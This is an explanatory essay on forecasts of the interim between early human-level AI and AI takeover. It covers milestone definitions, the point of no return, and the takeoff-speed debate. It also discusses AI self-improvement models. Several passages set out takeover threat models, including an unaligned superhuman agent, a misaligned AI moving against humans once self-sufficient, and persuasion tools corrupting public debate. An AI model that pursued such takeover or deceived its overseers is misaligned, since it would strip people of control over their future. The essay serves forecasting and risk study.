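# The period between early human-level AI and AI takeover: how long it might last, and whether it would be turbulent or quiet

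## What is the interim period, and where does it begin and end?

The interim period runs from the arrival of early human-level AI to AI takeover. Early human-level AI is about as capable as skilled people at most cognitive work but does not yet clearly surpass them. AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control of the world, either against human wishes or in a way that people cannot reverse. It may happen with or without force. It may also never happen, in which case the period has no end.

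People who work on AI risk care about the length of this period because it may offer the best conditions for their work. Researchers would have strong AI tools and could study systems close to the ones they fear. Ten years would give governments time to pass laws and companies time to find and fix faults, but if the period lasted only three months, most of the protection would have to exist before it began.

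Takeoff, the rise of AI from about human level to superintelligence, is a related idea with a different endpoint. AI could become superintelligent within a year but still need many more years to gain control of anything. It could also gain control without ever becoming superintelligent.

### Milestones for the beginning

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people now use the term for so many things that it no longer identifies a particular date. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an AGI era, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

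George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces part of the confusion about AGI to people conflating how many things a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore dates AGI to the first machines that had language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says today's models do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn.

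The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, has largely dropped the term. Its newer forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses a sequence of more exact milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI that an AI company would rather keep than its whole human software staff | With no human coders, and using 5% of the company's computing power, it keeps the work going as fast as human coders would without AI |
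| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI that can do all of the software side of AI research | It also matches the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
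| Superintelligence (ASI) | An AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

Research taste is skill at choosing, designing and interpreting experiments, as distinct from writing the code for them.

All four tests measure the future system against the present-day world, so the standard stays fixed while the economy changes. To count as TED-AI, a system must be able to do any tenth of those jobs on half of the AI computing power in the US, but it need not do them all at once. TED-AI could therefore exist well before there were enough chips to replace the workforce, and employment figures would be a poor way to detect it.

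"Twice as far above" needs a scale, and the AI Futures Project spells one out for a narrower milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. Imagine drawing endlessly many people from whatever process produced the company's real research staff. Find the percentile at which the AI would fall among them, and convert that percentile into standard deviations from the median on a bell curve. Writing *s* for the result, the condition is:

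*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)]

If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it, a level that fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach. The comparison is looser for superintelligence in general, because it has to cover nearly every kind of cognitive work.

Forecasters often use the Automated Coder as the start of the period. This milestone is narrower than early human-level AI because it covers only programming, but programming is a large part of how AI companies build their next AI systems.

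### Why the beginning has no sharp date

Exact definitions are of limited help. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes three thresholds of automation in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Adequacy comes when machines can keep a field going at all without people. Parity comes when losing the machines would slow the field more than losing the people would. Supremacy comes when the field would go faster without people, as in chess, where a human partner is now a hindrance. The Automated Coder is at about parity, because it is defined by comparing the loss of the programmers with the loss of the AI. At that point, people would probably still be better at important parts of the job, and firing them would still do damage.

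Cotra doubts that anyone will easily notice when AI becomes adequate for AI research, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just do it. She would not be completely shocked to learn that this had already happened. She counts AI research as fully automated if firing the leading company's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary. She thinks changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

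### The end, and the point of no return

Takeover is even harder to date. In an earlier piece for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says it is confusing what should count as one, and she thinks it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for key physical work. Being able to seize power is also different from seizing it, since a system with that ability might act immediately, years later, or never. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

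In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued that people preparing for a takeover should plan around the point of no return, the date after which people can no longer much change the outcome. This date can come years before the takeover itself. Suppose AI takes over in twenty-five years, but the last real chance to prevent it passes in fifteen. A career plan that takes twenty years to produce results would then be too late, even though the takeover would still be five years away.

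In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue what people want. Rivals are about to build their own versions, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger, so they will release unaligned systems. The only defence against those is another unaligned system. The conquest might take years, but nobody could stop it.

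In another scenario, no single AI is very powerful. Companies use weak, narrow systems throughout the economy, and capabilities are improving much faster than safety methods. AI is bringing in so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow it down or keep it out of positions of power. People wish they had done the safety research earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

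In the remaining example, which requires the least advanced technology, AI is good at persuasion but not yet at much else. Persuasion tools have made public argument so tribal that no company or government will take the risk seriously. The people who worry about AI may also have fallen out with each other, or become worse at working out what is true.

The contained superhuman agent is the strongest of these examples, because people who fail to act in time get no second chance. The other two are political defeats, which are sometimes reversed, for example when an accident changes public opinion or funding runs out. Calling them points of no return assumes that no such reversal would come soon enough. The date also depends on whose influence is being considered. Kokotajlo defines it by what people working to reduce AI risk can still do, and a small community of researchers could lose its influence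 while a large government kept plenty. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the broader sense, in which human decisions in general can no longer change the outcome.

Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz both expect influence to be lost gradually rather than on a single day. Kokotajlo says the loss could take several years and may already have begun. Mowshowitz still finds it useful to speak of a point, just as one can say that a process has clearly begun without saying exactly when. The idea of such a point has affected planning most, by moving every deadline earlier.

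### Three clocks

People who disagree about how much time is left are often measuring the time to different events. Mowshowitz lists six, including the arrival of an AI with a particular capability, the first impact in the physical world, the point of no return, and a takeover that everyone can see. It helps to distinguish three clocks for the interim period. The capability clock tracks AI progress through the milestones from Automated Coder to superintelligence. The physical clock tracks how far AI could act and survive in the material world without people. The steering clock tracks how far people can still change course.

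Cotra's idea of a self-sufficient AI population offers a definite physical marker for the interim period. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Intelligence alone is not enough for this. AI systems might be capable of running the power stations while people still did the job, and the systems would then be in trouble if those people vanished. Cotra expects an ambiguous stretch here too, when robots are everywhere but a few human workers remain and it is unclear whether machines could replace them. In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she says she thinks self-sufficiency is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never come.

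In *AI 2027*, the clocks differ by about three years. The scenario centres on an explosion of AI capability in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what people want, gets its chance to move against humans only around 2030, because it must first automate enough of the economy to survive without them. A person who watched only for open conflict would think there was time until 2030, but the steering clock could run out well before then, once the AI was too capable and useful for anyone to shut down.

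These events could also happen in a different order. AI systems could take over before they are self-sufficient, if they can govern while still depending on human labour. The point of no return could even come before human-level AI, if persuasion tools can ruin public reasoning before AI is good at much else. In that case, there would be no interim period if we define it as ending at the point of no return.

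### Several transitions, field by field

Human-level AI will also probably arrive through many events rather than one, because AI overtakes people at different times in different kinds of work. Each field can pass through three stages. In the human stage, people clearly outperform machines, though machines start to help a little. In the mixed stage, which some researchers call a cyborg period, people and machines have different strengths and do better together than either does alone. In the AI stage, machines do as well by themselves, and human help adds little or does harm. A field therefore has two transitions, one into the mixed stage and one out of it. For programming, the Automated Coder falls somewhere between the two.

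Chess and Go have gone through the whole sequence. Global supply chains have been in the mixed stage for decades, and programming, visual art and financial trading entered it more recently. Some fields may skip the mixed stage, and others may never reach the AI stage.

The order in which AI masters different fields could strongly affect how the interim period unfolds. If AI becomes good at helping people coordinate before it becomes good at AI research, rival companies or states might use it to negotiate limits on more dangerous systems. If it first becomes good at research and at shaping culture, public opinion could shift quickly and in odd directions while the technology advanced rapidly. Governments might nationalise the laboratories, or a movement might treat handing power to AI as a virtue. The order would be very hard to predict, so the ability to correct course would be more useful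 than a detailed plan.

On this view, the mixed stages are the time to act. People working with AI can do more than people could before and can see more clearly what advanced systems are like, and companies will probably be making their main decisions about how to use those systems. A mixed stage in one or two important fields, such as research or persuasion, would probably make the whole world feel strange long before AI matched people at everything.

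How much all this lengthens the interim period depends on how closely progress in one field is tied to progress in the others. Cotra expects AI research and the production of AI's physical inputs, such as chips and power, to set the pace for all other fields. If she is right, the other transitions would soon follow a breakthrough in AI research, and the gaps between fields might be a few years. If each field has its own obstacles, such as scarce data or customers who insist on a human, AI could lead in some kinds of work and trail in others for decades.

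### Where AI stands in December 2026

Whether the interim period has begun depends on what one takes as its marker. It can be said to have begun if the marker is expert-level problem solving, but not if the marker is a machine that could take over whole jobs. AI systems now match or beat experts on many tasks with clear rules and checkable answers, but they are less dependable in long, loosely defined work. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its release in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office processes. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next, so the result also depends on what one counts as the system. AI also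 speeds up AI research, and AP (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) still places the Superhuman AI Researcher ahead, probably in 2027, and gives TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows down by much. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher, sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom 吴 cites, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point even afterwards.

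## Why do some expect an abrupt passage and others a gradual one?

Karpathy's expectation that AGI will blend into ordinary growth is one side of an argument older than today's AI systems. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in 2008. Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when inventions built on one another for decades and no single moment stood out. Yudkowsky thought AI would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the dispute from that debate to Paul Christiano, who took up the gradual side ten years later.

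### Bostrom's classes and the crossover point

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. In a fast takeoff, AI would become superintelligent before any government could react.

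*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives the model behind this conclusion in one line:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a fixed team of people does all the work and the work gets no harder, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Bostrom's crossover is the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its improvement. Optimization power then rises with the system's intelligence, and if recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes exponential.

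Growth would be faster still if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system more intelligent, fell. Bostrom saw several ways this might happen near human level. One last insight could make many existing parts work together. An AI that reads quickly could absorb the whole internet. Its owners could also buy far more hardware.

Bostrom's argument is weak on the period before crossover. It requires either explosive growth while people still do most of the work, or a crossover soon after AI reaches human level. The reading-group notes use Google to show how distant a crossover can be. If Google made searching 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. The speedup would approach 10% only if Google's products also handled nearly everything else its employees do.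 AI that can write code and run experiments for an AI company comes much closer to that condition than a search engine does.

In the discussion below the notes, one participant doubted that the easy gains would still be available when AI reached human level, because an AI that could read at enormous speed would already have read most of the internet by then. Developers have since trained language models on much of the public internet, and bought hardware on a huge scale, long before the models approached human level. A sudden gain from either source now looks less likely than it did in 2014.

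### Christiano's case for gradual change

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano argued that the strongest AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI should come first, because worse versions of things are easier to build, and that it would change the world almost as much. He thought most of the history of technology fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

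Investors also have a reason to fund weaker systems first. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained a weaker AI that transforms the economy, and earned very large profits for six months. The stronger AI could arrive without a weaker one before it only if everyone had passed up that opportunity.

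Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He argued that before any system is great at this work, another will be mediocre at it, and people will use it. In 2021 he described AI progress accelerating smoothly, with doubling times of twelve months, then six, then three. Such progress would be gradual but very fast, because if the doubling times keep halving, they add up to only twenty-four months. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of change to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the last. In the mathematical model it discusses, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

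To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. The four years have to end before the one year begins, since otherwise any one-year doubling would pass the test. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

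Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output for a doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 but had not doubled in the twelve centuries immediately before. This case nearly qualifies, but it does not strictly count because output had doubled within the twelve centuries ending in 1200, before a decline. We can also learn little about AI from such cases, because growth before modern times was so slow and the estimates are so rough.

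Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", a name that has confused people ever since. If two worlds reach superintelligence on the same day, the gradual one will already have had years of economic growth several times faster than normal, with governments and companies struggling to keep up, while life in the abrupt one will have looked fairly ordinary until shortly before. People who hold the "slow" view therefore expect more upheaval, and expect it sooner. By Bostrom's measure, a takeoff of a few years would be moderate rather than slow. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is further away, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed, but people who expect gradual change usually also expect AI's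 large effects to come later, counting from today.

How people should prepare depends on which kind of passage they expect. If it is gradual, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to see what is happening. But no single group would be in control, and plans could go out of date before people finished carrying them out. If it is abrupt, researchers must have safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error on similar systems, but whoever builds the first such AI could act without persuading everyone else. Christiano, who argued that a gradual takeoff was more likely, still gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

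### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered the essay in 2021 and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. He did not dispute that every invention has forerunners, but he argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect.

Yudkowsky thought AI that improves AI could have a threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction does, with improvements that die out below some level and keep building on themselves above it. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, their number falls about 22,000-fold over ten thousand generations. If each produces 1.001, their number grows about 22,000-fold, though the two reactors would be nearly identical in design.

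Yudkowsky's main example from nature was the step from chimpanzees to humans. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but broadly similar, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could improve those abilities greatly. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness and would find such changes early. Yudkowsky accepted that this could change the curve of AI progress. He still thought the example proved that a small change in design can produce very broad abilities, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

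He also expected rules to stop early AI from adding much to output in housing, medicine and most other large industries. Designing a vaccine can take a day, he said, while getting permission to sell it takes years. A good self-driving car might win approval only after AI had ended the world. Very powerful AI could act without anyone's permission. On this view, output stays close to its usual trend until such AI arrives, even if the technology improves steadily.

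He also argued that a smooth curve in one quantity can hide a sudden change in another. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better test score, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Language models are similar because researchers measure them by how well they predict text, and that score improves fairly steadily. The writer Gwern pointed out in a comment that nobody could have said beforehand which scores would make a model useful rather than a toy. A person can therefore predict the score correctly without knowing when AI will be able to do something dangerous.

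They also disagreed about the AI industry. Yudkowsky gave examples of small groups that overtook much larger fields because they tried something different, such as the Wright brothers with their aeroplane and DeepMind with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano said such jumps happen where nobody has yet spent much money, and that by the time companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, they would already have found the easy large gains.

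### What each side left unanswered

A mediocre self-improving AI may well come before a great one, but Christiano did not show how long before, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it could be five days as easily as five years. Yudkowsky also asked what kind of AI could double the world economy over four years without anyone using it or its successors to build something far more powerful in that time. Christiano never described one in detail. He did partly answer the problem of institutions, arguing that AI could raise the output of factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. That is reasonable, but even if some countries built a great deal, total world output might still take more than four years to double.

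Yudkowsky never said where his threshold lay or what people would see as AI approached it. Christiano kept asking for predictions that would separate their views, but got few. Both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to end with everybody suddenly dying, so almost any evidence before that point would fit both views. Yudkowsky also gave no specific reason why a rich and crowded industry would overlook the crucial step, except that other industries had overlooked things. He conceded that the industry's mainstream work might lead directly to AGI, but thought the outcome would be fatal anyway.

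Another weakness of the threshold argument is that it works best if AI gives little help with AI research until it can do all of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the situation to a laboratory where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some of the problems. The interns are still useful, and the spread of coding assistants since 2021 has shown that partial ability is useful in AI research too. Progress could still accelerate suddenly later, for example when AI takes over the last human task, but AI would already have sped up the field by then.

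### Capability and use can come apart

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's effects on society will keep pace with its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the forecasting literature by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, treats these as separate questions. The research organisation RAND published it in April 2026. Language models wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked it against the original sources. The review distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widely available products, and both of these from when it measurably affects work, productivity or security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

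Combining the speed of capability gains with the speed of diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the economy, gives four possibilities:

| | Slow diffusion | Rapid diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Rapid capability gains** | Great advances inside AI companies, with little for outsiders to see | Powerful AI transforms the economy almost as soon as it exists |
| **Gradual capability gains** | Change over decades, as with electricity | Modest improvements spread quickly and add up to a transformed economy |

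Christiano's prediction belongs at the bottom right and Yudkowsky's at the top left, so they differ on both questions. The top left is the hardest to prepare for, because employment and growth figures would look reassuring and the best evidence, such as how much research the companies' own AI does, would be in private records. Sarma and colleagues want companies to share such data with regulators or independent evaluators.

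Electricity is a precedent for slow diffusion. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts a similar delay for AI. But AI may spread faster than electricity did, because companies can deliver software over the internet almost immediately, and a sufficiently capable AI might help remove the obstacles to its own use.

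The RAND review describes a further view, which neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky argued for, in which AI capability runs into persistent bottlenecks. On this view, even after AI had automated all AI research, a shortage of hardware, data or new theoretical ideas could delay superintelligence by a decade or more. The interim period would then be long for technical reasons, whatever institutions did.

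### How the two views have fared by 2026

Christiano was right that people would use AI heavily before superintelligence arrived. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. In 2021 he put worldwide spending on AI research and development at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to grow enormously. Yudkowsky doubted that regulation would leave enough potential profit to attract that much investment. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together now invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. AI also contributes to AI research well before it can do all of it, as Anthropic's faster pace of development suggests.

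The economic half of his prediction has not come true so far. World output is growing much more slowly than 19% a year. The RAND review cites a study that found minimal effects on the Danish labour market through early 2024, and a trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones, so it is better evidence that people misjudge AI's usefulness than that AI is useless today. Economists also suggest that firms may have to reorganise and retrain for years before a new general technology shows up in productivity figures, which would explain the delay under either view.

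Anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030, and an economic explosion immediately after it, should expect the passage to count as abrupt by Christiano's test, even if AI's abilities rise smoothly all the way. Suppose AI caused world output to double during 2030. For the passage to count as gradual, output would need to have doubled already between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If growth in 2026 is about 3%, it would have to average about 25% a year over the next three years. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that output would double over four years before it doubled in one, about four points lower than before the debate.

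World output may also be a poor measure of how strange things have become, because a very large technical difference can barely change the measured total. If AI makes half of a $100 basket of goods ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about $50, because the other half now accounts for nearly all the price.

Evidence on whether AI progress is smooth is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, as one would expect if progress followed a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports faster progress. Its survey of experts and skilled general forecasters began on April 20, 2026. By May 8, an Anthropic model could complete, with 80% reliability,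 software tasks that take people about three hours, which was already within the range of the median forecasts for the end of the year. However, progress can be faster than forecast without a sudden jump, and faster progress shortens the passage whether it is abrupt or gradual.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually agreed to bet on whether AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did, and AI systems reached gold-medal scores there in July 2025. That counts a little in Yudkowsky's favour, though success in a mathematics contest is almost no evidence about whether AI research has a threshold.

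### What surveys say about the gap

Few surveys have asked experts directly how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts on this in 2012 and 2013. They defined human-level AI as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, so most respondents thought a passage of two years or less unlikely and one of thirty years or less probable.

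The overall figures depend a good deal on who replied. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Bostrom and Müller had organised or hosted, and its medians were 15% and 90%. The medians were 5% and 50% among the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers. Everyone answered before large language models existed, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

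AI Impacts ran the most recent large survey of AI researchers in October 2023, with 2,778 participants. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that they could do the same for every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time needed for economic deployment, but AI Impacts asked in both cases only whether such machines could be built. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. Small differences between surveys about the length of the passage to superintelligence should be treated with caution for the same reason.

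*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. They disagreed about whether AI could recursively improve itself, when that might begin, and how dangerous it would be.

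## How long from automated AI research to superintelligence?

The researchers in those interviews disagreed about a feedback loop. If AI does the work of AI research, better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI. Progress that accelerates through this loop alone, without more chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. If one happens, superintelligence could follow the Automated Coder within months; otherwise, the gap is more likely to be several years. Both estimates concern only the capability clock, because a superintelligence would still need robots and factories before it could do without people.

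### How the loop works

The AI Futures Project's model centres on software efficiency, which measures how little computing power a company needs to train an AI of a given ability. If efficiency rises tenfold, the company can train the same AI with a tenth of the computing power, or use the same computing power to train a better one. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, explained its feedback loop in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research.

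If AI is already doing the research, improving its software gives it better research taste. It then picks more informative experiments, and the company learns more from the same chips. Lifland defines research effort as the number of experiments multiplied by the value of each, so doubling taste doubles effort. Effort adds up into a research stock, which is roughly everything the company has learned so far. A larger stock makes the software more efficient, and a better AI then does the next round of research. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further gain in efficiency takes more research than the last.

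Two numbers determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down. M is how many tenfold gains in research effort come from one tenfold gain in software efficiency. If M is 0.5, for example, tenfold better software multiplies research effort by about 3.2, the square root of ten. β is how many tenfold gains in research stock it takes to get one tenfold gain in efficiency. Progress accelerates if M exceeds β, because AI then gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

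A single doubling shows why. Once efficiency has doubled, the company does 2^M times as much research each month, but the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the last one did. So:

Length of the next doubling = 2^(β − M) × length of this one

Here is an invented example in which β is 1 and the first doubling takes four months.

| M | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
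|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 23 months | 5 weeks |
| 1.0 | The same | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 81 months | 14 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Raising M from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for all ten from almost seven years to less than two. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, since halving it halves every total in the table.

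If M stayed at 1.2 forever, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 31 months. Software cannot improve without limit, so the loop must eventually slow. The AI Futures Project includes limits on intelligence in its model and finds that they usually make little difference before superintelligence. If M is below β, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings continue, and the company can buy more chips in the meantime.

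Lifland expects a very fast intelligence explosion, if there is one, to come mostly from better research taste rather than from faster coding. A company with unlimited programmers could code any experiment instantly, but it would have no more chips to run experiments on and would be no better at choosing which experiments to run. As he recalls, unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about fifteenfold in the model. Taste has a limit too, but better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so the shortage of chips takes longer to limit progress.

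### Estimating M and β

Lifland and his colleagues build M from two estimates. The first is how much more the best researcher at an AI company gets out of each experiment than the median researcher does. They took this mainly from surveys, and Lifland's median figure in December 2025 was 3.7 times. The second is how quickly AI will move through that human range, which they based on how fast AI had passed from poor to expert human performance in other skills. They set β by running the model over the years since the early or mid-2010s and matching it to actual progress.

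With Lifland's median values, M is about 0.25 and β is about 0.32, so better taste alone would not make progress accelerate. According to the AI Futures Project, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Doubling research speed takes about four doublings of software efficiency, so each of those would take only about 5% longer than the last.

The gap between M and β is small compared with the uncertainty about them. M exceeded β in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, the doublings shortened at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In August 2026, Lifland raised both estimates behind M because of new tests of research taste by P-Zero Research. He raised the best researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4 times, and AI's speed through the human range by about a tenth. Those changes raise M by about 16%, to roughly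 0.29, which is still slightly below β if β has not changed.

The estimate of β also comes from years in which people did nearly all of the research, so it may not hold once AI does most of it. M depends on what happens to research taste above the best human level. There are no data on this, so nobody knows how much better a superintelligent researcher would be at choosing experiments.

### From *AI 2027* to the newer forecasts

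*AI 2027* used a simpler method. For each pair of milestones, the forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from one to the other without the new AI's help, then divided by how much the AI would speed up the work. In Lifland's example, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months if AI makes research five times as fast.

Dividing in this way is valid because the people and the AI start from the same point and face equally hard problems. The weakness is the estimate of how many years people would need without the AI. To make it, researchers would have to imagine that their company had built a superhuman programmer but nobody could use it for research, so they had to reach the next milestone by themselves. Lifland says it is hard to know how to ask anyone about this. He based part of the forecast on Kokotajlo's ideas, which he extrapolated to further milestones.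 The method also assumed that the company would get no more chips.

*AI 2027*'s forecast of when coding would be automated contained a plainer mistake. It assumed that an AI that doubles the speed of research would permanently double the pace of progress, even though discoveries get harder to make. Lifland gives the example of an AI that could speed up today's research a million times. Even that AI would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to the best possible.

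The newer model corrects this and lets the supply of chips grow. Its median time to superintelligence is longer than in *AI 2027*, but it gives extremely slow transitions a lower probability, because a company can still progress by adding hardware if its software feedback loop weakens. In December 2025, with Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. His own forecasts were higher, 30% and 60%. He thought the model left out factors that would speed up the transition, such as AI improving the design and production of chips. Companies with almost unlimited AI labour might also switch to kinds of research that need fewer large experiments.

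Lifland still gave a 40% chance that the passage would take three years or more. Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast towards a faster passage, though he trusted the model less on this question than on when the Automated Coder would arrive. He expected little evidence about the speed of the passage to emerge during 2026, and he thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than the exact settings.

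In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which revised the model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI with a better algorithm. This can take months, but they had previously assumed that a better algorithm improved the automated researchers immediately. The change made the predicted transition to superintelligence somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely.

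They also said their forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had assumed this all along, although their published notes implied that they had allowed for political and other delays. Companies or governments might slow development down, so the passage could take longer than the percentages suggest.

Halstead adjusted his own forecast for things the model still omits. He capped the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI (an AI that matches the best human experts) at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations, because AI might speed up chip production. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, in case some step that nobody has modelled cannot go faster. Retraining was one such step until August, so the minimum seems sensible, but both adjustments are guesses.

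The model has 33 settings, some of which matter far more than others. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. It objects that a single setting in the larger model, which controls whether the length of task AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. That criticism is about when the period starts. The August revision partly answers it by also using programmers' speed-up from AI and AI companies' revenue to date the milestone, but neither measures M or β directly.

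### How many years of progress in one?

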